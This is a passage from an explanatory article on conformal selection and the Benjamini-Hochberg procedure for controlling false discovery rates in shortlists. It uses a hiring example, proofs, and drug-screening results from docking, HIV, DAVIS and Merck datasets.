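The usual requirement for a p-value is stricter. Among cases where the null hypothesis is true, no more than a share *a* can have a p-value of *a* or less. Conformal p-values can fail this requirement. In the example, an unqualified newcomer gets a p-value of 0.05 or less by ranking in the top five of a group with 79 other unqualified people. The chance of that is 5 ÷ 80, or 6.25%, which is above the 5% allowed.

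With the clipped score, the chance that a non-target gets a p-value at or below *a* is roughly *a* divided by the share of non-targets. If half the candidates are non-targets, it is about 10% at the 5% level. Jin and Candès put the chance at more than 9% in a case of this kind. The nonconformity score they print for that case doesn't produce the p-values they state, but the clipped score would give 10% on the same data.

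The difference arises because the null hypothesis is about the candidate's unseen outcome and so is itself random, as *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) stresses. That outcome is related to the information the model used to compute the score.

The weaker statement is the relevant one for shortlisting, because a false selection requires both that the candidate is a non-target and that the user selects them. If the employer selected every newcomer with a p-value of 0.05 or less, the expected number of false selections would be at most 50 × 0.05 = 2.5.

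But those 2.5 could still be most of the shortlist, which is the multiple-testing problem again. Jin and Candès used HIV data in which only about 3% of the molecules are active. They selected every molecule whose 90% prediction set contained only "active", which amounts to selecting every p-value up to 0.10. About 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure avoids this by making the cutoff depend on how many candidates have small p-values.

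### Calibrating on non-targets only

A user who wants p-values that meet the usual requirement can leave the past targets out altogether. If *K* of the *n* past candidates were non-targets, the formula is

*p*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>non-target</sup> = (1 + number of past non-targets scoring at least as high as *j*) ÷ (*K* + 1).

This p-value estimates the share of non-targets who score as high as the candidate. The clipped p-value has the same numerator but divides by the whole calibration set, so it estimates the share of *all* candidates who are non-targets and score that high. Jin and Candès noted that the two are linked by an exact identity:

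*p*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>clipped</sup> = (*K* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) × *p*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>non-target</sup>.

In the example the factor is 80 ÷ 100, so clipped p-values are a fifth smaller:

| Unqualified past applicants scoring at least as high | Clipped p-value | Non-target-only p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.0375 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 79 | 0.80 | 1 |

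The newcomers rank in the same order in both columns, but the choice of column matters because the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure compares the p-values with fixed limits. Smaller p-values can therefore lengthen the shortlist but never shorten it. The gain is large when targets are common. If only 19 of the 99 past applicants had been unqualified, the factor would be 20 ÷ 100, and the clipped p-values would be a fifth the size of the others. In the HIV data, the factor is about 0.97, so clipping makes little difference.

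The gain comes from using the base rate in the calibration data, so it depends on that base rate holding in the new pool. Non-target-only calibration doesn't use the base rate and, as Choi points out, requires only that non-targets' scores follow the same distribution in the past data and the new pool. Its guarantee is also slightly stronger, because it holds for any fixed set of true outcomes among the new candidates rather than only on average over possible outcomes. Users therefore have good reason to prefer the clipped version if they trust the past base rate, but should accept the larger p-values if they doubt it.

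### What a better model changes

An unqualified newcomer has a 1 in 80 chance of outscoring all 79 unqualified people among the 99 past applicants, whether the model gives everybody a random number or scores every qualified person above every unqualified one. A qualified newcomer also has a 1 in 80 chance with the random model, but a 100% chance with the perfect one.

A better model therefore increases power by giving targets smaller p-values. It doesn't affect validity, since the p-values are valid even when the scores are random numbers. Someone who uses a poor model should expect a short or empty list rather than one full of undetected errors.

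Jin and Candès saw this pattern when they simulated eight kinds of data and trained three types of model on each, with 1,000 training cases, 1,000 calibration cases and a target FDR of 10%. The FDR stayed below 10% throughout, but power varied widely. Gradient boosting found the most targets in most settings, while another type of model did better in two settings where some outcomes were much harder to predict than others. The clipped score always had more power than outcome minus prediction. Power also fell as the outcomes became noisier, because no model can identify good candidates with confidence if the available information does little to predict their outcomes.

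With clipped scores, only the order of the candidates matters. Halving every score or converting it to another scale leaves the p-values unchanged, so the model's scores don't need to be accurate as probabilities. Jin and Candès's analysis for large samples found that the best order ranks candidates by their chance of being a target, which can differ from ranking them by expected outcome. Suppose again that the requirement is a rating above 7. If the errors are normal, an applicant with an expected rating of 8 and a standard deviation of 4 has about a 60% chance of meeting it, while one with an expected rating of 7.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has about a 95% chance. A model trained to predict the average rating would rank the first applicant higher, which would make the shortlist worse.

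The number of calibration cases limits how small a p-value can be, however good the model is. With *n* calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), which is 0.01 for the employer with 99 past applicants. A laboratory that needs p-values as small as 0.001 must have at least 999 calibration cases, none of which it can use to train the model. Bai and Jin found in simulations that the best split of past cases between training and calibration varied with the kind of data.

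## Setting the cutoff with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The employer in the worked example has 99 past applicants on record, 79 of them unqualified, and 50 new applicants. Suppose that the new applicants' p-values are as follows:

| Conformal p-value | Number of new applicants |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 3 |
| 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.06 | 3 |
| above 0.2 | 37 |

The employer will accept an FDR of 20%, so the target FDR, *q*, is 0.2. The number of new candidates, *m*, is 50. The employer still has to decide how small a candidate's p-value must be for them to get an interview.

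### Why a fixed cutoff fails

The employer wants to limit false selections to 20% of the shortlist. Selecting everyone with a p-value of 0.2 or less gives a shortlist of 13 but does not ensure this, because it limits false selections to 20% of all applicants, or an average of ten.

A smaller fixed cutoff has the same weakness, because the number of non-targets that pass it grows with the pool and hardly depends on the model's quality. In the HIV data that Jin and Candès used, each test pool had about 8,200 molecules, of which roughly 250 were active. At a cutoff of 0.10, about 820 inactive molecules pass. Even a model that found all 250 active ones would give a list that was 77% inactive, so the 80% they observed was not mainly due to a poor model. At a cutoff of 0.01, more than 35% of the molecules they selected were still inactive.

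The same cutoff of 0.01 would work well in a pool where half the molecules were active, because far more active molecules would pass alongside the same few inactive ones.

### What Bonferroni's correction protects against

Bonferroni's correction selects a candidate only if the p-value is at most *q*/*m*. Each candidate then has at most a *q*/*m* chance of being a false selection. Adding up these chances for all *m* candidates shows that the probability of making even one false selection is at most *q*. This bound holds however the p-values depend on each other.

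The correction also controls the FDR. The false discovery proportion is 0 when there are no false selections and at most 1 otherwise, so its average, the FDR, can't exceed the probability of at least one false selection.

This protection is valuable when one error can make the whole decision wrong. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of researchers who compare several new treatments with a standard one, intending to adopt just one of those that appear better. If one of those is a false positive, patients may receive it.

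In the example, Bonferroni's cutoff is 0.2 ÷ 50 = 0.004. With 99 past cases, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so no applicant passes, not even the four who outscored all 79 unqualified people on record. The employer would need at least 249 past cases for anyone to pass.

### The procedure

The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure uses a cutoff that depends on the p-values themselves:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and call the *k*-th smallest *p*<sub>(*k*)</sub>.
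2. Find the largest *k* for which *p*<sub>(*k*)</sub> ≤ *qk*/*m*.
3. Select the *k* candidates with the smallest p-values. If no *k* meets the condition, select nobody.

With 50 applicants and *q* = 0.2, the limit for the *k*-th smallest p-value is 0.004 × *k*:

| *k* | *k*-th smallest p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.004 | no |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.008 | no |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.012 | yes |
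| 4 | 0.01 | 0.016 | yes |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.028 | yes |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.040 | yes |
| 11 | 0.06 | 0.044 | no |
| 13 | 0.06 | 0.052 | no |
| 14 | above 0.2 | 0.056 | no |
| 50 | above 0.2 | 0.200 | no |

The largest *k* that meets the condition is 10, so BH selects ten people, compared with none under Bonferroni and 13 under the uncorrected cutoff. The two smallest p-values exceed their own limits, but the people they belong to are still selected because BH selects everyone up to the largest *k* that meets the condition. The easiest way to find this *k* is to start with the largest p-value and work down until one is within its limit.

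The limit for *k* = 1 is Bonferroni's cutoff, and the limit for *k* = *m* is the uncorrected cutoff *q*. BH therefore selects everyone Bonferroni would select, and only people the uncorrected cutoff would also select.

This rule is older than Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 paper. According to *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001), R. J. Simes suggested it informally in 1986, and someone else had done so about 20 years before that. The rule doesn't control the familywise error rate, which was the standard criterion at the time, but the 1995 paper proved that it controls the FDR.

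Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 paper illustrated the procedure with a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. The trial's report included 15 comparisons of deaths, bleeding and other events. At the 5% level, three differences, in allergic reactions and bleeding, were significant under Bonferroni's correction. A fourth, a reduction in deaths, was also significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because its p-value of 0.0095 was below its limit of 4 × 0.05 ÷ 15 = 0.013.

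### An estimate of the false share

The limits come from a simple estimate. If the employer selects everyone with a p-value of at most *a*, the number of non-targets selected should average no more than *m* × *a*. The employer can also count how many people the cutoff selects. With the cutoff at the *k*-th smallest p-value, this gives

estimated false share = *m* × *p*<sub>(*k*)</sub> ÷ *k*.

This estimate is at most *q* exactly when *p*<sub>(*k*)</sub> ≤ *qk*/*m*. BH therefore chooses the longest shortlist for which the estimate is at most *q*.

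| Cutoff | People selected | Estimated non-targets among them | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 0.02 | 7 | 1.0 | 14% |
| 0.03 | 10 | 1.5 | 15% |
| 0.06 | 13 | 3.0 | 23% |

The uncorrected cutoff of 0.2 selects the same 13 people as a cutoff of 0.06, so their estimated false share is 23%, above the target. Adding a fourteenth person, whose p-value is above 0.2, would raise the estimate to more than 70%.

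*The Randomized BH* (Deng and Fu, 2026) rewrites the procedure as a direct count, which gives the same estimate without p-values. Two of the unqualified people on record scored higher than the applicants with a p-value of 0.03. The p-value formula adds one more, which makes three unqualified people per 100 with scores at least that high. The new pool has 50 people, so it should contain about 1.5 such people. Ten new applicants scored that high, so the estimated share of unqualified people among them is 1.5 out of 10, or 15%.

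Because the cutoff depends on the whole pool, an applicant's chances depend on who else applies. Suppose another 50 people had applied, all with p-values above 0.2. Every limit would be half as large, the estimated false share for the top ten would double to 30%, and BH would select nobody. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, observed the same effect in simulations, where a candidate could gain or lose a place while its score and p-value stayed the same. The effect is statistically justified because a larger pool gives more unqualified people the chance of a lucky score, but it may be hard to explain to the ten applicants who would lose their interviews.

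We also have reason to distrust the 15% estimate, because the procedure looked at many cutoffs and chose one whose estimate was low enough. Searching through cutoffs on the same data is one way users end up with inflated hit rates, so we need a proof that the FDR stays within the target despite this search.

### The theorem and why it holds

Jin and Candès proved that if the model is fixed, the nonconformity score is monotone, and the past and new candidates are independent draws from the same population, then BH applied to conformal p-values satisfies

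FDR ≤ *q*.

This holds for any model, any distribution of scores and outcomes, and any number of past and new candidates. The FDR is an average, so the employer's list of ten could still contain more than two unqualified people. If a population contains no targets, every non-empty list is entirely wrong, and the theorem means that at most a share *q* of pools produce a non-empty list.

The proof splits the FDR into one contribution from each candidate. On a list of *k* people, each non-target adds 1/*k* to the false discovery proportion. If every candidate contributes at most *q*/*m* on average, the total is at most *q*. For the 50 applicants, *q*/*m* is 0.4%.

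The next step uses the *oracle p-value*, which is the p-value with the candidate's true outcome in place of the threshold. For a non-target, it is never larger than the real p-value, because the nonconformity score is monotone. If BH has selected a non-target, replacing that person's p-value with the oracle version leaves the list unchanged, because the p-value was already below the cutoff and can only decrease. Since this holds for every false selection, a bound on the FDR with oracle p-values is also a bound on the real FDR.

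Oracle p-values are easier to work with because they are uniform (every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely), provided that ties are broken at random. Suppose the list always has ten people. The cutoff is then 10 × 0.004 = 0.04, so a candidate's oracle p-value is below it 4% of the time. One error in a list of ten adds 10 percentage points to the false discovery proportion, and 4% of 10% is 0.4%. If the list always had 20 people, the cutoff would be 0.08 and each error would add 5 percentage points, which again gives 0.4%. A longer list raises the cutoff but reduces the effect of each error by the same factor.

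Real lists vary in length, and the length can depend on the candidate's own p-value. What the proof needs is

Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (1/*k*) × P(the list has *k* people and *p*\* ≤ *qk*/*m*) ≤ *q*/*m*,

where *p*\* is the candidate's oracle p-value and the sum runs over all lengths from 1 to *m*. The inequality could fail if small p-values for non-targets tended to coincide with short lists, because each error would then make up a larger share of the list.

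### Why the shared past cases do no harm

An example with two candidates shows how dependence between p-values can break the guarantee. Suppose both candidates are non-targets and *q* is 0.2. BH selects at least one of them if either p-value is at most 0.1, or if both are at most 0.2. Suppose also that whenever one p-value is below 0.1, the other is above 0.2, and whenever one is between 0.1 and 0.2, the other is too. Then the first p-value is below 0.1 in 10% of cases, the second is below 0.1 in a different 10%, and both are between 0.1 and 0.2 in another 10%. BH makes a false selection in all of these cases, so the FDR is 30%, above *q*, even though each p-value is valid on its own.

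Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof ruled this out by assuming that non-targets' p-values are independent. Conformal p-values don't meet that condition, because every new candidate is compared with the same past cases. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that BH also works under a kind of positive dependence they called *positive regression dependency on each one from a subset*, or PRDS. Here the subset is the non-targets. PRDS means that as one non-target's p-value goes up, the other p-values never become more likely to be small. Formally, P(**p** ∈ *D* | *p*<sub>*i*</sub> = *x*) must not decrease as *x* increases, for any non-target *i* and any set *D* with the property that a list of p-values in *D* stays in *D* when some of them increase.

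Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, proved that conformal p-values have this property when used to find unusual cases in new data. Jin and Candès extended the result to candidates with unknown outcomes. The shared past cases push all the p-values in the same direction. So when they make an unqualified candidate's p-value small, the list tends to be longer, and a false selection makes up a smaller share of it.

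Bates and colleagues calculated that the p-values of two ordinary cases compared with the same *n* calibration cases have a correlation of 1/(*n* + 2), or about 1% when *n* is 99. Even this small correlation can invalidate other methods. Fisher's combination test merges all the p-values to test whether a pool contains any unusual cases. At the 5% level, its false alarm rate should be 5%, but it is 20.5% when there are three times as many new cases as calibration cases, and many of both. Small correlations add up over many candidates, so the guarantee for BH depends on the direction of the dependence as well as its size.

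Users who can't establish PRDS can make BH more cautious by first dividing *q* by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that BH then controls the FDR under any dependence. For two candidates the divisor is 1.5, exactly the inflation in the example above. For 50 applicants it is about 4.5, which reduces the 20% target to 4.4%, and the employer would interview nobody instead of ten people. The proof that PRDS holds doesn't cover every variant of the method. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023) explains that PRDS can fail if the user weights past cases to make them resemble a different pool.

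For exchangeable data without ties, Jin and Candès gave another proof that avoids PRDS. They pool one newcomer with the 99 past applicants, using true outcomes for all 100, and hide which of them is the newcomer. The comparisons between this group and the other 49 newcomers don't depend on who is who, and they determine how long the list will be if it includes the hidden newcomer. Jin and Candès then reveal the newcomer's rank, which is equally likely to be any of the 100. Since the list's length is fixed before the p-value is known, the calculation with 4% and 10% applies unchanged.

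### What simulations show

Jin and Candès also tried the Bonferroni correction in their eight simulated settings. It had an FDR close to zero but almost no power, although it used the same clipped p-values as the most powerful version of BH. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times with pools of 10 to 1,000 candidates, and BH's results were similar for all pool sizes.

Bonferroni's correction found so few targets because its cutoff was very strict. With 100 candidates, the cutoff was 0.10 ÷ 100 = 0.001. With 1,000 calibration cases, a candidate who scored higher than every past non-target had a p-value of at most 1/1,001, which is just below the cutoff. A candidate who scored lower than even one past non-target would almost certainly miss it. Very few real targets can score that high when the outcomes are noisy.

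The gap is often smaller with p-values that can take any value. Benjamini and Hochberg simulated 32 tests in which every null hypothesis was false, and Bonferroni's correction detected 42% of the effects while BH detected 65%. With four tests, two of them with real effects, Bonferroni detected 62% and BH 70%. BH gained most when there were many tests and many real effects, because each additional small p-value raises the limit for the others.

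With the clipped score, the FDR in Jin and Candès's simulations was often very close to the 10% limit. BH is usually more conservative. With p-values valid in the usual sense, it keeps the FDR at or below *q* times the share of non-targets. An employer who set *q* at 20% in a pool that was 80% unqualified would get an FDR of at most 16%, and would probably miss some qualified applicants as a result.

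Clipped p-values recover this loss. Choi shows that running BH on them at level *q* is equivalent to running it on the larger p-values, computed from non-targets alone, at level *q*(*n* + 1) ÷ (*K* + 1), where *K* is the number of past non-targets. In the example this level is 0.2 × 100 ÷ 80, or 25%, and 80% of 25% is the intended 20%. When *q* is 20%, BH selects the same ten people with either kind of p-value. When *q* is 18%, it still selects ten with the clipped p-values but only seven with the others.

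In three of the eight settings, the FDR fell as the outcomes became noisier, even though the predictions got worse and the lists got shorter. Jin and Candès point out that the FDR is roughly the average chance of failure among the selected candidates, given all the information available to the model. If even the most promising candidates have a 20% chance of failing, no rule based on the same information can regularly produce a list with an FDR of 10%. BH must then return an empty list much of the time, and the user has to accept a higher *q* or find more informative data.

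### The smallest possible shortlist

A list can also be empty because there are too few past cases. No conformal p-value from the standard formula is below 1/(*n* + 1). For BH to select *k* people, the *k*-th smallest p-value must be at most *qk*/*m*, so 1/(*n* + 1) must be at most *qk*/*m* too. Rearranging gives

*k* ≥ *m* ÷ (*q*(*n* + 1)).

For the employer, this is 50 ÷ (0.2 × 100) = 2.5. The shortlist is therefore either empty or has at least three people, so even an outstanding applicant could not be selected alone.

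Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee a list. With *q* at 10%, the minimum is five. Four applicants have the smallest possible p-value, but the fifth has 0.02, which is above the limit of 0.01, and every later p-value also exceeds its limit. BH therefore selects nobody, although four people outscored every unqualified applicant on record. The estimated false share among those four is 12.5%, just over the 10% target. The empty list is poor evidence that the pool had no qualified applicants.

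Dividing the minimum by *m* shows that BH must select at least a share 1 ÷ (*q*(*n* + 1)) of the pool or nobody, whatever the size of the pool:

| Calibration cases | Minimum share selected, *q* = 10% | Minimum share selected, *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 10% | 5% |
| 999 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 9,999 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

This is a serious restriction for drug discovery, where libraries are huge and active compounds are rare. Piazza and colleagues scored 7.7 million compounds. With 999 calibration compounds and a 10% target, the shortest non-empty list from that library would have 77,000 compounds. To allow a list as short as theirs, which had 93, the laboratory would need measurements on about 828,000 compounds not used for training.

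Hennhöfer and Preisach calculated how much the minimum list length can reduce power. With 1,000 ordinary calibration cases, 1,000 new cases and a 10% target, the minimum is ten. If the new cases include ten unusual ones and the model scores all of them above every ordinary case, BH always finds all ten. With only five unusual cases, the power of the same perfect model drops to 3.1%, because five ordinary new cases would also have to outscore all 1,000 calibration cases to fill a list of ten. There are about as many new cases as calibration cases, so this is roughly as likely as five heads in a row.

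The minimum depends only on *m*, *n* and *q*, so a better model cannot solve this problem, but the user can check for it before scoring anyone. If the minimum exceeds the number of targets the pool could plausibly contain, every non-empty list must include some non-targets. Choi points out that FDR control then limits how often the procedure can select anybody. Calibrating on non-targets alone would raise the minimum slightly, from three to four for the employer, because *K* replaces *n* in the formula.

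Jin and Candès's original formula removes the minimum p-value by multiplying the extra one in the numerator by a separate random number between 0 and 1 for each candidate. An applicant who beats all 79 unqualified people on record then gets a p-value between 0 and 0.01, and the theorem still holds. With *q* at 10%, the employer would shortlist at least one person in about 83% of draws and nobody in the rest, even with the same applicants and scores. Many employers would find it hard to defend a shortlist that depended on a random draw.

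Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, prove that giving the smallest random numbers to the highest scorers can make the p-values invalid, though it may seem fairer. In their simulations, it pushed the FDR above the target. They also show that independent random numbers are valid but generally can't replace a larger calibration set, because they add no information about how high non-targets tend to score.

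## What drug screening shows

Drug screening offers some of the clearest evidence on shortlists, because a laboratory can test the shortlisted molecules and count how many work. Many published hit rates come from *docking*, in which a program fits each molecule in a library into a three-dimensional model of a protein and estimates how tightly it would bind. Docking scores are calculated from approximate physics rather than learned from past outcomes, but chemists use them in the same way as a trained model's scores. They rank the whole library and test a few molecules from near the top, so the scores of the chosen molecules are open to the same inflation.

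### How scoring errors fill the top ranks

Since 2016, the number of molecules that chemists can readily obtain has grown from 3.5 million to over 29 billion, most of which suppliers make only on request. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, studied how this growth affects docking. They docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three proteins, then drew random subsets of increasing size and examined the top-ranked molecules in each.

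The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved by a roughly constant amount each time the library grew tenfold. The single best score improved faster, but because of scoring errors rather than an unusually good fit to the protein. For example, the program put hydrogen atoms in the wrong places or underestimated the energy needed to strip water from the molecule. In a screen of 1.3 billion molecules against the sigma-2 receptor, over 98% of the top 100 had misplaced hydrogen atoms.

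In the normal model of the winner's curse, every molecule's error comes from the same bell curve, so the top scorers are overrated but still much better than average. The model doesn't predict that artifacts, a small separate group of molecules with very large errors, can fill the shortlist as the library grows. Their number grows in proportion to the library, while the number of molecules a laboratory can afford to test stays about the same. Lyu and colleagues give an example in which one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact and the laboratory tests the top 100. A library of a million molecules contains ten artifacts, which waste 10% of the tests. A library of a billion contains 10,000, enough to take all 100 places.

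Chemists can correct a scoring error once they know about it, but these errors are hard to find in advance because they differ from protein to protein and are too rare to show up in the usual trial runs on known molecules. Lyu and colleagues therefore suggest also picking some molecules from below the very top ranks. They simulated a laboratory that picks 20 molecules from each of five bands, the first covering ranks 1 to 100 and the last covering ranks 100,001 to a million. For large libraries, this reduced the share of artifacts among the picks from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

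For two of the proteins, earlier experiments had tested about 500 molecules from across the range of scores. The hit rate rose with the score at first, then levelled off. In a library of a billion, the molecule ranked 500,000th may therefore be about as likely to bind as one near the top, and less likely to be an artifact, so picking further down the list may not be wasteful.

### Using a second score to find artifacts

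Another solution is to rescore the top molecules with a different method, since an error peculiar to one program is unlikely to recur in another. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tested this idea on AmpC, a bacterial enzyme and antibiotic target. According to *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a Practical Fragments blog post about the work, the team rescored more than 1,400 high-ranking molecules that a laboratory had already tested. The two scores were highly inconsistent for 268 of them, and 262 of those showed no activity even at 200 micromolar.

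The team then took 128 very high-scoring molecules that nobody had tested. The second score flagged 39 of them as likely artifacts. In the laboratory, none of the 39 worked at 200 micromolar, while 51 of the other 89 (57%) did.

Without the second score, the hit rate would have been 51 in 128, or 40%. Filtering on the second score removed 39 of the 77 failures and no hits. The other 38 failures passed both scores, so 43% of the shortlist was inactive even with a very good filter for artifacts.

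Flagged molecules are sometimes active, even though none of these 39 was a hit. Six of the 268 in the earlier set had shown some activity, and at that rate a batch of 39 would contain no active molecule about 41% of the time. In screens against other proteins, the filter flagged one potent molecule for each of three proteins and none for six. The filter's accuracy also depends on the choice of second score. One alternative caught at most 24 of the artifacts and flagged nine molecules that did bind.

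### Larger libraries still gave more hits

In *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025), researchers docked 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC, tested 1,521 of them, and compared the results with an earlier screen of 99 million molecules in which 44 were tested. The larger screen had twice the hit rate and found about fifty times as many inhibitors, some of them more potent. If artifacts dominated whole shortlists, the larger screen should have had a lower hit rate.

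A chemist's blog post, *Virtual screening. Validated*, reports that 5 of 44 molecules (11.4%) inhibited the enzyme in the smaller screen, as did 290 of the 1,296 tested molecules that ranked in the top 1% (22.4%) in the larger one.

The two findings are compatible because the artifacts are concentrated at the very top of the ranking. Lyu and colleagues found almost none beyond the first 100,000 ranks, whereas the top 1% of a library of 1.7 billion molecules contains 17 million. A larger library contains many more good molecules, and the laboratory can benefit from them as long as it doesn't test only the first few hundred ranks.

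The size of the benefit from larger libraries is less certain. The two AmpC screens used different selection methods, since the larger one included both hand-picked molecules and molecules chosen by score alone. The smaller screen also tested only 44 molecules. Even if its true hit rate had been 22.4%, it would have produced five or fewer hits about 5% of the time. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* also reports better results from a library of 2.6 billion molecules than from one of 7 million, but warns that its smaller screen, with 34 molecules tested, was underpowered.

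Physics-based docking scores remain informative among high-ranking molecules. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* examined 1,293 molecules tested against the enzyme AmpC, of which 247 were inhibitors. In a random pair of one inhibitor and one non-inhibitor, the inhibitor had the better docking score 76.5% of the time. Two machine-learning scores ranked these molecules less accurately, with 68.1% for Boltz-2, which predicts binding strength, and 60.5% for a confidence score from AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures.

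### What small batches do to a reported hit rate

The AmpC team also drew smaller samples from its 1,521 molecules to see what a less ambitious laboratory would have reported. The hit rates settled down only when a sample contained several hundred molecules. Simple probability gives the same picture. If the true hit rate is 22.4%, about 95% of batches will have a hit rate in these ranges:

| Molecules tested | Range of observed hit rates |
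|---|---|
| 44 | 11% to 34% |
| 100 | 14% to 31% |
| 400 | 18% to 26% |
| 1,296 | 20% to 25% |

Testing a small batch makes a hit rate less precise but doesn't bias it. Bias arises when people pay attention mainly to the screens that went well, just as it does when a user keeps the best of several models. Among 20 equally good screens with a true hit rate of 22.4%, the highest observed hit rate will average about 34% if each screen tests 44 molecules, and about 26% if each tests 400. *Virtual screening. Validated* describes anecdotes and cherry-picking as common in the field, so the hit rates that become well known are probably somewhat inflated.

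A hit rate also depends heavily on what counts as a hit. *Efficient Discovery of Potent AKR1B10 Inhibitors Using Co-folding Model Boltz‑2* describes a screen in which a trained model supplied the scores. Of the 40 compounds tested, 28 inhibited the enzyme AKR1B10 at concentrations below 10 micromolar, a hit rate of 70%. Only seven did so below 1 micromolar. The AmpC results show the same sensitivity:

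| Molecules tested | Looser requirement | Stricter requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,296 from the large AmpC screen | 22% (below 400 micromolar) | 13% (below 166 micromolar) |
| 89 that passed the artifact filter | 57% (some inhibition at 200 micromolar) | 21% (below 50 micromolar) |
| 40 chosen with Boltz-2 | 70% (below 10 micromolar) | 17.5% (below 1 micromolar) |

The rates of 70% and 57% are weak evidence of which screen had the better score, because the proteins, libraries and requirements all differed and the batches were small. With 40 tests, an observed rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 82%.

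### Conformal selection on the HIV data

None of these docking screens used conformal selection, and it would be hard to apply to them. Docking laboratories usually test only molecules that scored well, so the tested molecules are not exchangeable with the rest of the library. With a library of a billion molecules, even the minimum shortlist would be far too long to test.

Jin and Candès tried the method on the much smaller HIV collection, which has 41,127 molecules. They randomly assigned 60% of the molecules to training, 20% to calibration and 20% to a test pool whose outcomes they hid from the method. A small neural network scored each molecule from a list of its structural features. They repeated the whole experiment with 100 random splits, and Jin and Candès report these averages for the clipped score:

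| | *q* = 10% | *q* = 20% | *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed FDR | 9.6% | 19.6% | 49.5% |
| Power | 7.9% | 17.4% | 41.0% |
| Molecules selected | 26.5 | 64.2 | 240 |
| Approximate p-value cutoff | 0.0003 | 0.0016 | 0.015 |

The last row is the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff for a list of that average length in a pool of about 8,225 molecules. Fixed confidence levels did so badly on the same data because their p-value cutoffs were too loose. Even 99% confidence corresponds to a cutoff of 0.01, about 30 times looser than an FDR of 10% requires, and more than 35% of the molecules selected at that level were inactive.

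At *q* = 10%, about 24 of the 26.5 selected molecules were active. A laboratory picking at random from a pool with 3% active molecules would have to test about 800 molecules to find as many. But the list left out 92% of the active molecules in the pool.

Raising *q* finds more active molecules, but a growing share of the molecules added are inactive. Raising it from 10% to 20% adds about 38 molecules to the list, of which roughly 10 are inactive. Raising it from 20% to 50% adds another 176, of which roughly 106 are inactive. If the next assay is cheap, the longest list may be the best choice, because it contains about 120 active molecules, compared with 24 at 10%. A target of 10% makes more sense when each follow-up is expensive and the laboratory needs only a few good leads.

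The low power is partly due to the model. Jin and Candès trained the network for only three passes through the data so that the experiment would run on an ordinary processor, and they note that a better network might find more. The amount of calibration data also matters. With about 8,200 calibration molecules, the shortest list the standard formula can produce at *q* = 10% is ten molecules. With a tenth as many calibration molecules, the minimum would be about 100, nearly four times the average length of the list.

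Users can't reuse the resulting score cutoff in another project. At *q* = 10%, a molecule needed a score of about 0.8 to make the list, while at *q* = 50% the cutoff was usually between 0.2 and 0.4. Jin and Candès stress that these values are specific to the model they trained. Piazza and colleagues also used a cutoff of 0.8 for their CDK9 screen, but the HIV result doesn't indicate what share of their compounds would fail.

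### Binding strength and the Merck data

In the HIV data, every molecule is either active or inactive. Jin and Candès also used the DAVIS dataset, which records how strongly drugs bind to proteins for 30,060 drug-protein pairs. Some proteins bind drugs more readily than others, so a pair counted as a target if its binding strength exceeded the 70th, 80th or 90th percentile of the training pairs with the same protein. Because the threshold varies by protein, the method can select a pair with a lower predicted binding strength than one it rejects.

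The FDR stayed within targets of 10%, 20% and 50% for all three requirements. The choice of nonconformity score mattered much more than in the HIV data. The clipped score gave an FDR close to the target, while outcome minus prediction gave one far below it and lists with fewer of the strong pairs. Power fell as the requirement became stricter. Each threshold relied on training data for the same protein, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform on a new one.

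Bai, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Selection for Efficient and Accurate Compound Screening in Drug Discovery*, compared the method with one that chemists already had. They used 15 datasets that the drug company Merck released for a prediction competition in 2012. The datasets contain between 1,569 and 37,388 compounds each and cover properties such as potency, unwanted side activity and absorption. The researchers looked for compounds with activity below a given limit, as in a search for drugs that don't act on a protein other than their target. Between 6% and 57% of the compounds qualified.

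The older method, eCounterscreen, divides the distance between a compound's predicted activity and the limit by an estimate of the prediction error. It then searches past data for a cutoff on this ratio that gives an acceptable share of false selections. Bai and colleagues used random forests, a standard type of prediction model, for both methods and repeated the comparison on 100 random splits of each dataset.

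Conformal selection kept the observed error rate at or below the target almost everywhere. eCounterscreen often exceeded the target when the researchers used only a tenth of each dataset, especially for strict targets, and sometimes did so even with all the data. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the cutoff search, which can go wrong when past data are scarce. Overall, conformal selection found at least about as many good compounds as eCounterscreen, and clearly more on two datasets. It was also faster, taking 39 seconds on the largest dataset, compared with 71 seconds for one version of eCounterscreen and 22 hours for another.

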